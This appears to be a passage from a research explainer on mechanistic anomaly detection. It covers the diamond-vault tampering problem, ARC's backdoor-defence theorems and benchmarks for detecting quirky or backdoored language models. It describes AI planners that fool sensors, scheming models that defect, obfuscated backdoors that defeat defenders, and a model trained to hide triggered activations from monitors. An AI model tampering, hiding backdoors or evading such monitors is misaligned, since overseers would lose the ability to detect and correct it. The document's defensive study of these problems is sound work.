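A prime meets the condition in step 2 trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself and n − 1 divides n − 1. In a Carmichael number, the same condition holds through a coincidence among several factors. (The number must also have no repeated prime factor. For 9, p − 1 is 2, which divides 8, but 9 fails the test.)

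There are 78,498 primes below one million but only 43 Carmichael numbers, so people who saw random numbers pass the test would reasonably explain it with the idea of a prime. But the test can mislead them when they use it to search for a prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among composites. In an extreme case, they might search for a prime that is a multiple of 3 and greater than 3. No such prime exists, so the search continues until it reaches 561, which is a Carmichael number.

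In the vault, the forecast image corresponds to the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number. A planner that searches for actions with a good-looking forecast could end up with tampering, just as the number search ended up with 561. An AI could exploit a trick it is unable to recognise, because a search like this only has to find something that passes the test, and the number search found 561 without having to recognise it as composite.

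Christiano finds it extremely weird that a predictor could, in some sense, not "know" whether the smiling people in its forecast are real, and so be unable to answer honestly. He resists concluding that such a case is not an alignment failure, even though the model isn't withholding information, because the AI's plans could still be competent enough to disempower humanity and because "knowledge" is too vague a concept for drawing a sharp line.

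### Better tests and how to find them

Primality is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because better tests exist. Miller–Rabin, which Christiano calls Rabin–Miller, uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots modulo an odd prime, namely 1 and −1. If aⁿ⁻¹ ≡ 1, we halve the exponent and look at the result, which must be a square root of 1. If it is 1 again, we keep halving for as long as the exponent is even. For 561 with a = 2:

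| Power of 2 | Remainder modulo 561 | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 | 561 passes the Fermat test |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 | nothing yet, so we halve again |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 | 561 is composite |

The last row shows that 561 is composite because 67² = 4,489 = 8 · 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 that is neither 1 nor −1. This also helps factor 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 · 68 is a multiple of 561, the prime factors of 561 must be divided between 66 and 68, and 66 contains 3 and 11 while 68 contains 17. For any odd composite, at most a quarter of the possible values of a fail to show that it is composite, so the chance that twenty random values all fail is below one in a trillion.

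Another test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, then (a + X)ⁿ ≡ a + Xⁿ (mod n), because n divides all the middle coefficients of the expansion. For n = 561, the coefficient of X³ is not a multiple of 3, so the identity fails. Writing out the full expansion would take too long for a large n, so the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r and keeps only r terms.

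A distinguisher for primes and Carmichael numbers exists, but someone who had found the Fermat test might never find it. Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into either of the stronger tests automatically. The stronger tests are also more complex, so even if training easily produced the Fermat test, producing them might be much harder. Fermat stated his theorem in 1640, but the stronger tests date from the 1970s or later. A general procedure for strengthening tests would have had to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano thinks would be very hard.

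He suggests that if a stronger test could be described by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomize, and if this took fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, then finding the stronger test might be no harder than finding the Fermat test. He thinks this is plausible for AKS in particular. The two tests are closely related, since setting X to 0 in the AKS identity gives Fermat's congruence, aⁿ ≡ a. But even a short description would not guarantee that the stronger test is as easy to find, because gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can find one short program much more easily than another.

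### Existence and construction

In a reply to Christiano's post, included in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton separates two readings of the claim that mechanisms can be distinguished. On the weaker reading, there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input x and outputs which mechanism the model M uses on x. On the stronger reading, there is an efficient algorithm that takes M and outputs a program that does this. Primality satisfies the weaker reading because good tests exist. The stronger reading requires a general method that would take the Fermat test and return one of these good tests, and nobody knows such a method.

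The vault's owner needs something like the second, because even if an algorithm exists, overseers who have only the predictor's weights can't use it without a way to find it.

Christiano agreed that the first reading was not enough but thought the second, taken literally, was implausible. A circuit that outputs 1 if A or B does can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can recover A and B without a key. A distinguisher still exists, since someone with the key could undo the obfuscation and check A and B, but nobody can find it from the circuit alone. This didn't worry him much, because whoever produced the obfuscated circuit must have had the key. If gradient descent can find the circuit, it should be able to find the key too.

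He therefore wanted a version in between, a method that would take the model, an explanation of its mechanism, and advice no harder to learn than the model was, and return a distinguisher. The cryptographic example fits. For any fixed N, one of its prime factors is enough to tell the two cases apart, and it has only about half as many digits as N. Whoever made N by multiplying two primes already has this advice, while anyone who finds N later would have to factor it.

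### What else would fail

If some tampering has no efficient distinguisher, the problem extends well beyond mechanistic anomaly detection. Attempts to train a reporter for the diamond usually look for a training signal that rewards honest answers. But gradient descent can't find an algorithm that doesn't exist, so, as ARC points out, an honest reporter would be impossible to learn even if the overseers had perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations.

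Interpretability would have the same problem. Researchers might understand every step of the Fermat test and still be unable to tell whether a given number passed because it was prime. Similarly, they could understand a predictor completely and still be unable to tell why a particular forecast looked good.

The Alignment Research Center post also considers debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many AI assistants. Both are meant to let people oversee reasoning they couldn't check alone. But if the best way to plan is to search against an opaque predictor, the judge or assistants need to know what that predictor's forecasts mean and have no way to find out. Christiano finds some consolation in the possibility that these methods would fail by producing AIs that are too weak to compete rather than AIs that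 tamper. But a large gap in competitiveness could also be catastrophic if developers fail to coordinate.

Recursive reward modelling, in which people use existing AIs to help evaluate the next one, could still work if the people and their AIs could protect the sensors from systems that use opaque predictors. Christiano finds this very plausible but thinks it needs further assumptions about the world. If planning against a learned predictor is an effective way to make decisions, a capable system would end up doing it internally, so research on how training shapes an AI's values or habits would not avoid the problem. He adds that these difficulties might remain manageable for a long time even in fairly pessimistic scenarios, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

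### Three fallbacks

Christiano discusses three ways to deal with tampering if distinguishing mechanisms turns out to be impossible in general. One is to make tampering harder than the task itself, by using many redundant sensors and having teams study how someone could fool them. AI systems could help design the sensors. People would only have to settle a debate about whether a given record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering, not prove that no rebellion is happening. They could be very conservative and reject anything avoidably strange. The contest would be between AIs that use opaque predictors and all the other AIs, rather than between AIs and people.

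This approach depends heavily on how the predictor generalises, including what it takes a "sensor reading" to be. Christiano is also frightened by the world this approach would create, in which the most capable AIs "want", in a strong sense, to tamper and fail only because the defenders have more physical power. A single mistaken assumption or outside shock could end that advantage.

Another possibility is to make the sensors strong enough that a planner can't fool them without trying. Suppose a convincing fake requires 40 correct yes-or-no choices, while protecting the diamond requires 15. A planner that chooses at random gets all 40 right about once in a trillion plans and all 15 right about once in 33,000. If it examines a million plans, it will find about 30 good ones and almost certainly no fakes, even though its predictor can't tell them apart. But a skilled planner might make each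 choice correctly 90% of the time, and 1.5% of its plans would then be convincing fakes just because it is competent. If a fake required 400 correct choices, the chance would fall below one in 10¹⁸, and the planner would practically have to be aiming for a fake to produce one.

Overseers would then have to show that whatever proposes the plans can tell deliberate tampering from honest work, even if the predictor can't. Christiano sees this as the main obstacle, because a proposer might also succeed without telling them apart. But he finds it hard to adapt the primality example to this setting, which suggests to him that the problem here may be fundamentally different.

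Finally, overseers might rely on the AI to know what is going on. Researchers would need a formal definition of knowledge, an algorithm that detects any tampering the AI knows about, and evidence that the AI really does understand its situation this well. Christiano suspects that examples like the Fermat test are possible only because being prime is close to a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a robbery has a great deal. A predictor with a detailed mechanical model of cameras, people and light may therefore be unable to confuse tampering with safety in this way. Overseers could also keep measuring how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the world, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning. He describes this as a vague catch-all, but thinks it deserves attention because an AI that tampers without knowing it would be so strange.

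### Theorems about backdoors

The conjecture has no formal statement, so it cannot yet be proved. ARC's researchers have proved theorems about the related problem of detecting a backdoor, a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem through a game. Let F be a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1.

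1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f in F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* in F. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that the two differ on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

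The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose instead that the attacker knew the trigger first, and that each function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. Then f could be the function that returns 1 on the trigger, and f* one that returns 1 on some other random input. The defender would almost always see a function that returns 0 on the given input, and could do no better than guess.

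With unlimited computing time, defence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of the VC dimension times ε, or 1/2 if that is larger. The defender trains a new function on samples from the suspect one, uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input, repeats this many times with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, each round can use about two million samples with at most a 20% chance that f and f* differ on any of them. The defender then wins about 99.85% of the time.

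ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if a scheming model misbehaved at a rate much higher than one over its VC dimension, it would probably have done so during training, and training would have removed the behaviour. This is encouraging, but ARC doubts that the defence would carry over to scheming models. The defence works because fresh samples almost never include a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a scheming model works out for itself when to defect. If training produced a schemer once, training a replacement could produce another.

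An efficient defender can succeed for some classes of functions but not for others. Christiano and colleagues show that any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is also efficiently defendable. Defence can be easier than learning, at least if programs may consult a shared random function. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker starts from a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, changes its value only at the trigger, and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even given the full circuit and the trigger.

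This doesn't refute Christiano's conjecture on Benton's weaker reading, because a program that checks whether the input equals x* is a trivial distinguisher. It does count against the stronger reading, because an efficient defender can't tell from the finished circuit that its input is the special one.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

With decision trees, looking at how a function computed its answer can take much less computation than learning the function again. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Christiano and colleagues' defence flags an input if its leaf is too deep.

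Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the altered tree. The trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, j + k must be at least 60, so at least one of the depths is 30 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that depth, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender can find it by evaluating that tree once.

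Formulas built from AND and OR gates are harder to defend this way. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats the strategy of flagging inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. With four inputs, the original formula is "x₃ and x₄", and the altered one is equivalent to "x₃ and x₄, or x₁ and x₂ and x₃". They differ only on 1110. Read's version of the altered formula mixes the two ways of outputting 1 at every stage, so that every combination of values occurs at each gate at least an eighth of the time, however many inputs there are. Rewriting it in the plain form exposes a part that is almost never 1 when there are many inputs. With 30 inputs, that part is 1 on about one random input in 540 million. So a defence may have to rearrange a computation before it can detect the rare mechanism. Whether formulas in general are efficiently defendable remains open.

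None of these theorems covers benign distribution shift. Ordinary inputs in the game always come from D, so the defender never has to judge a situation that is new but benign. Like other tests of rarity, the rule about deep leaves could flag a genuine defence the first time someone tries to rob a vault.

### Watching the training

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result more favourable to defenders for the case where an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on labelled examples installs a secret trigger condition, the training procedure has learned that condition. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can rerun the procedure to get a program that recognises triggers. A condition that no efficient algorithm can learn can't be installed this way.

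Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. Both stayed at chance when the key was random and recovering it was a hard cryptographic problem. This doesn't contradict ARC's circuit theorem, because ARC's attacker chooses the function directly. The result is of limited use to the vault's owner, who has no labelled examples of tampering to learn from. It is similarly limited for a scheming model, whose trigger need not appear in its training labels.

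ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its circuit construction. But most trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, because people can't follow how they work. Overseers, however, can see more than the finished weights. A defender in the construction who had the attacker's original key could compute what the function should have returned on the trigger and notice that the answer had changed. ARC compares this key to information about how a model was trained, and suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation.

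In a 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer writes that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms, so that whenever the model learns a fact, the overseers' estimator receives it too. In Winer's example, a model learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. An estimator that had also learned this could predict the harm from a plan to use those compounds, even if no person knew about it. Arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but Winer thinks they can probably be extracted from the training process.

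This is close to the advice Christiano asked for in 2022, which would be no harder to learn than the model and would let overseers build a distinguisher. It is still only a plan, and Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it. He says he would regard continued failure on simple models as a huge red flag.

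## Experiments with new inputs and new mechanisms together

### What a fair test needs

To measure how well a detector works, experimenters have to know which outputs are anomalous, so they train the anomaly into a model or write it into a dataset. Erik Jenner writes that such a test needs a network, some trusted inputs, and a mix of normal and anomalous untrusted inputs. The detector learns from the trusted inputs. It may also see the untrusted ones in advance, but without labels, because using labels would make this ordinary supervised learning.

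The normal inputs in the untrusted set determine what the test measures. Suppose the trusted set consists of easy questions. If the normal test questions are also easy and the anomalous ones are hard, a program that only estimates difficulty will get a perfect score without using any information about the mechanism. If all the test questions are equally hard, the same program will do no better than chance. A fair test therefore needs both new inputs that the model handles by its old mechanism and new inputs that it handles by a new one, and the two groups should be about equally unlike the trusted set. No incidental feature, such as a particular word, should distinguish the anomalies from the normal inputs.

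The vault's owner would also want a harder test, in which some of the normal cases rely on a new but harmless mechanism. A detector might recognise that a model adds large numbers the same way it adds small ones, yet still flag every genuine defence of the vault that relies on a new mechanism.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Johnston and colleagues ran an experiment that largely meets the basic standard. They used "quirky" language models, which the non-profit research lab EleutherAI introduced in 2023. Each prompt asks what a named character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a certain city has more than 300,000 inhabitants. The model learns to answer correctly for Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb for Bob. That rule is sometimes right, so a correct answer can come from either mechanism.

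The 2023 detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, but the test had a flaw. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. For each task they fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on easy and hard questions with all the names. They then divided the data for the detectors like this:

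| | Alice-like names | Bob-like names |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter of the questions | Trusted set, using four of the names | In neither the trusted set nor the test set |
| Hardest quarter of the questions | Test set, using twelve other names; should pass | Test set, using twelve names; should be flagged |

The normal test cases differ from the trusted set in difficulty, questions and names, but not in mechanism. The AUROC compares only the two groups in the bottom row, where the questions are equally hard, so difficulty can't help the detector tell them apart.

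The names are still a weakness because the model has learned which ones are Alice-like. Although all the names are new to the detector, it could rely on that distinction instead of the change in how the model answers. The test also includes no harmless new mechanism, since hard questions for Alice require the same honest effort as easy ones.

### Features and scores

Johnston and colleagues compared several records of what the model did, which they called features, and several ways of scoring how unusual each record was. The simplest feature was the activations at various layers. They also used attributions and a variant called probe shift, which estimates how much an intervention in the network would hurt the performance of a small classifier that predicts the model's answers on trusted data. The scores included the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse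 the data are around an example with how sparse they are around its nearest neighbours.

| Feature and score | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
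| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat simple baselines that use only activations. Attributions, which were meant to reflect the mechanism more closely, gave almost no improvement on Mistral on average and did worse on Llama.

One of the other features resembles Xu's proposal to list every mechanism in the trusted set and flag the rest. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and one score counts the active features that never appeared on trusted examples. It reached 0.737 on Llama, about the same as the Mahalanobis score. The two had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so counting new features apparently made the same distinction as measuring distance. The attribution scores were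 more independent (one had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis score), but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not help.

Another method learned a reversible change of coordinates that turns activations into a simple standard distribution. On Llama, scoring examples by their density in the new coordinates gave only 0.581, while scoring them by Mahalanobis distance in the same coordinates gave 0.737. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements (0.642 on Mistral) and a measure of how easily rephrasing the prompt changed the answer (0.506, no better than guessing).

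All of these detectors score each example on its own. Others could use the whole unlabelled test set before scoring any example. The best of these, quantum entropy, searches for directions in which the test examples vary much more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This setting suits overseers who can collect anomalies over time and can tolerate missing the first ones. As EleutherAI notes, detection may also be easy here because Bob has a single unusual way of answering. If every anomaly were of a different kind, there might be no common direction to find.

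### Results by task

AUROC differs greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For each task, the next table gives the average AUROC over the detectors, with the best detector's AUROC in brackets. Choosing the best detector for a task requires labelled anomalies, which real overseers wouldn't have.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
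| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
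| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection worked well for arithmetic on both models but was unreliable for everything else. The detectors scored low on Llama for the hemisphere, inference and science tasks because Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on hard questions, so there was no anomaly to find. Llama did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than chance on average. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the methods might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

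An accidental imbalance in the data explains the failure on science questions. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a normal test example differed from the trusted set in its answer as well as its difficulty. When Bob wrongly said "true" to a hard question, he gave the usual answer in the trusted set, which may be why the Mahalanobis score on Mistral averaged slightly below 0.5 for this task.

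The answers to the population questions changed just as drastically, yet detection on Mistral was excellent. EleutherAI plotted the activations at a middle layer. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones, so benign novelty and the change of mechanism had moved the activations in different directions. The same kind of plot for the sentiment task showed no separation between Alice and Bob at the middle layer.

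Attributions did help in one case. On Mistral's inference task, the local outlier factor was near chance with activations (0.513) but reached 0.957 with attributions. Attributions can therefore reveal a change of mechanism that is not apparent from raw activations, but overseers would have to know in advance when to trust them.

### Small shifts among thousands of activations

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* tries to explain why detection was so much worse on Llama. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks outside arithmetic, meaning that a switch of character changed its answers less, but where detection failed its behaviour was often still clearly quirky. A better predictor was how far the two characters' activations lay apart. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all test prompts together, the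 separation at a given layer is

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / Tr(Σ),

where the trace, Tr(Σ), adds up the variances of all the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A rough calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose a layer has 4,000 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, for a total variance of 4,000. Normal examples then have an average Mahalanobis score of 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If S is 0.01, Bob shifts the activations by a squared distance of 40, which raises his average score to 4,040. His scores overlap heavily with the normal ones, and the AUROC is about 0.62. If S is 0.1, his average is 4,400 and the AUROC is above 0.99.

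In the first case, though, Bob's shift is about 6.3 standard deviations along a single direction, so someone who knew that direction could tell the characters apart almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis score misses the shift because it also adds up ordinary variation in thousands of other directions. The calculation is idealised, but it suggests that a detector can fail even when the network clearly represents the change of mechanism.

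Labelled anomalies make it much easier to find which parts of a model to examine. EleutherAI swapped activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character, and found that one connection between two late layers of Mistral played a large part in switching from one character's behaviour to the other's on several tasks. A detector couldn't use this method because the method requires examples of the anomaly.

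It is also unclear how much the successful detectors were responding to names. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis score was as good when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.828) as when they disagreed (0.790). A detector of mechanisms should achieve this, but so would a detector of Bob-like names. Mistral was barely quirky on modular addition, yet the detectors still averaged 0.88 there, which more strongly suggests that they were responding to names. However, scores were near chance on the three tasks where Llama had learned no quirk, so the names alone were not always enough for detection.

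EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve.

### A good ranking with useless alarms

AUROC depends only on how the examples rank, not on a threshold, and this matters a lot when the normal examples are new.

Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 on the trusted set. Every hard question moves the first by 5, and every Bob-like prompt moves the second by 5. Ignoring other variation, a hard question for Alice has a Mahalanobis score of 25 and one for Bob has a score of 50. The detector ranks every hard question for Bob above every one for Alice, so the AUROC is 1. But if the overseers set the threshold to flag 1% of trusted examples, it will be about 9.2, and the detector will flag every hard question for either character.

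The overseers could put the threshold between 25 and 50 if they had seen hard questions for Alice, but the trusted set contains only easy ones. So even the nearly perfect scores in the table don't show whether the detector would flag a benign shift in use. A fairer test would set the threshold using the trusted set, then measure the share of normal hard questions that the detector flags.

### Redwood's tampering benchmark

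In 2023, before EleutherAI's experiments with extra names, Redwood Research built a benchmark closer to the vault problem. Roger and colleagues gave each example several yes-or-no measurements, which stand in for the sensors, and a hidden label for whether the good outcome really occurred. On trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted set, some examples with good measurements have a good outcome and others have a bad one. The score is the AUROC for telling these two groups apart.

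This arrangement is fair in an important respect because both groups come from the untrusted set and have identical measurements. The detectors may learn from untrusted examples and their measurements, but not from the hidden labels. Roger and colleagues also trained other detectors with those labels to estimate the best achievable score.

| Dataset | Trusted examples | Results against that ceiling |
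|---|---|---|
| Python programs about a diamond | Programs built from 29 easy templates, without the 76 hard ones | Four methods clearly beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts | Best method well above the baselines but far below the ceiling |
| Conditional text revision | A restricted set of conditions, with no look-alike revisions | Best method above the baselines but still well below the ceiling |
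| Whether a program is correct | Functions of at most four lines | No method significantly better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to the ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that none did. They consistently report that all four beat the baselines by a wide margin.

Some of the untrusted profit stories are a particularly good check against detectors that merely flag novelty. In these stories the AI really does make the money, but by hacking, identity theft or forgery. Its plan sounds like tampering even though the bank balance is real, so a detector that reacts to suspicious words will raise false alarms. GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, telephoning the bank and analysing transactions. GPT-4 also supplied the hidden label by judging whether the account would hold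 the money, so the label may sometimes be wrong.

The text-revision task is much more artificial. Each example has a text and a list of instructions such as "if the text is joyful, add scientific language". The task is to determine whether the last condition on the list holds. If it does, a reviser adds expressions of joy, predictions and a reference to a film. The measurements check for these three features, but earlier instructions can add similar features and cause a false positive.

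A detector also depends on a predictor that can accurately predict the measurements. The predictor's AUROC on individual measurements was 0.97 for diamonds but only 0.77 for the program tests. Poor predictions probably explain much of the failure on the program tests, because a model that can't predict whether a program will pass a test may not have computed whether the program is correct.

### How much novelty alone achieves

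Roger and colleagues included one method that deliberately relies on novelty. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples, using only those with good measurements. The untrusted group contains both real and false successes, but the hope is that the false ones look stranger and so get higher anomaly scores. This "dirtiness" probe was among the four successful methods on the diamonds, and it also beat the simple baselines on the stories and the text revisions.

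Its success suggests that one of the two groups was less like the trusted set than the other. In the diamond programs, easy templates alone can never produce a false success, so every false success must contain at least one hard action, while a vault that is really safe might contain none. If a fraction r of the safe vaults had no hard actions, a program that only checked for hard actions would have an AUROC of (1 + r)/2, counting ties as half. If r were 20%, the AUROC would be 0.60, even though the program had no information about tampering.

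The diamond experiments come closer than the quirky-model experiments to including honest new defences. In an untrusted program, the protector and the robber can both use actions that never occur in the trusted set, and the diamond may still survive. However, Roger and colleagues excluded cases from the evaluation in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. They did so because a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering may reasonably disagree about these cases, and either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. Xu's plan that both builds the wall and pulls the tampering levers would be such a case.

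Two of the simplest methods failed on the stories. They fine-tune a model, or just a probe, to predict the measurements on the trusted set. As with the reporter in the vault example, predicting the truth and predicting the auditor's verdict fit this training data equally well. On the untrusted stories, probes trained this way scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate false successes above real ones.

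Probing after concept erasure finds the direction in the activations that separates untrusted examples with uniformly good measurements from all other examples, removes it, and then trains a probe on the trusted set. The probe can no longer use that direction to predict whether all the measurements look good, so it may have to use the truth instead. The method worked on the diamond dataset but less well on the story dataset.

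### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning, which Christiano helped Roger and colleagues design, is closer to the two-sensor rule because it tries to keep whatever normally makes all the measurements agree and to leave out separate acts of tampering. It trains the model to predict each measurement on every example. It also trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are good, but leaves out the untrusted examples in which they all are.

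Take a vault with a camera and a scale. The table shows two rules that the model might learn for its combined answer.

| Example | Used to train the combined answer? | "Is the diamond there?" | "Do both sensors show it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | yes | yes | yes |
| Trusted, diamond stolen | yes | no | no |
| Untrusted, only the camera fooled | yes | no | no |
| Untrusted, diamond safe | no | yes | yes |
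| Untrusted, both sensors fooled | no | no | yes |

Both rules fit every example used to train the combined answer. They give different answers only when someone has fooled both sensors, and the model is never trained to answer "yes" in that case. Ordinary training would include that case and push the model towards the second rule.

Exclusion fine-tuning doesn't force the model to choose the first rule, but there is a reason to hope that it will. To predict the individual measurements, the model may compute whether the diamond is present, and separately whether someone has fooled the camera or the scale. The combined answer can then rely on the diamond alone. It would need further connections to take the tampering into account, and nothing in the training rewards the model for building them. (Roger and colleagues' prose says that the method excludes untrusted examples with bad measurements,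 but their formula excludes the ones with good measurements, and only the formula fits this purpose.)

The argument fails if the model never represents the diamond separately, or if "both sensors show it" is easier to compute than "the diamond is there". Exclusion fine-tuning was one of the four methods that worked on the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. It performed poorly on the stories and did worse than the simple baselines on the program tests. These results give the underlying idea some support but don't show that the method is dependable.

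### Shared dependence on the weights

A more recent method tests whether two outputs depend on the same weights. In a 2026 machine learning conference paper, Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a trained network's weights. After each change, they measure how well the network still predicts the trusted examples and how well it still reproduces its original answer to the new input. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the answers probably depend on the same mechanism. If the correlation is low, the method flags the new input as anomalous.

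In the airplane and checkerboard example, changing the weights that detect wings will affect the network's answers to all pictures of ordinary airplanes, but not its answer to a picture it labels "airplane" because of the checkerboard. The method compares effects on outputs, so it does not test whether an activation is unusual.

Keenan and colleagues' detector identified backdoors far better than the activation-based methods did. In one test, they fine-tuned a small language model to respond with hostility whenever a prompt's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The detector had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.761 for the best competing method. When the trigger was a simple phrase, its AUROC was at least 0.987 at every stage of training, including on Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained a model to hide the difference between normal and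 triggered activations, the detector's AUROC was still 1.000, while that of the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.660.

Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means that a defence has no effect and 1 means that it stops the attack without reducing normal accuracy. Their best detector that judged images one at a time averaged 0.928 when attackers had altered 5% of the training images, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. When attackers had altered only 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

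However, these backdoor tests are not the fair test that the vault requires, because the detector did not have to accept difficult or unfamiliar inputs that the model handled normally. The trusted set consisted of clean examples held out from the experiment, and the detector had to separate more clean examples from triggered ones. EleutherAI's experiment on manipulated images has the same limitation. In that experiment, the Mahalanobis score reached about 0.8 on a standard classifier and was at chance on a hardened one.

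Other results from Keenan and colleagues suggest that benign novelty could cause false alarms. When they gave an image classifier photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its categories, the photographs formed their own groups, far from the clean images. They present this as a success because the method can also detect foreign inputs. For mechanistic anomaly detection, it would be a success only if the classifier handled the photographs by a different mechanism, which the experiment doesn't establish. They also tried quirky models and found that their method separated the characters as well as the answers, but this doesn't show that it would accept harder questions for Alice.

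Their theory gives another reason for doubt. They argue that a hidden backdoor must rely mostly on weights that can change without affecting the model's normal answers, because otherwise it would damage those answers and somebody would notice. Random changes to those weights affect triggered answers but hardly affect trusted ones, so the correlation is low. The same should be true of a legitimate defence that no trusted example has used. If the weights for setting a trap have no effect on quiet nights, changing them will spoil the forecast for a trapped robber but leave every trusted forecast unchanged, and the detector would then flag the trap.

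The method also needs more compute, because it has to evaluate and differentiate the network many times. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, then applying their method to the inputs it flags. This could work for simple triggers. But the Mahalanobis score was nearly random for the software-engineer trigger, so a first stage based on it would have to flag almost every input to avoid missing triggered prompts.

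Jenner also points out that Bob's rule of thumb and the backdoors were explicitly trained into a model, whereas a scheming model might attempt a takeover without ever having practised one. He warns that every benchmark with known answers could be a poor proxy for realistic cases.

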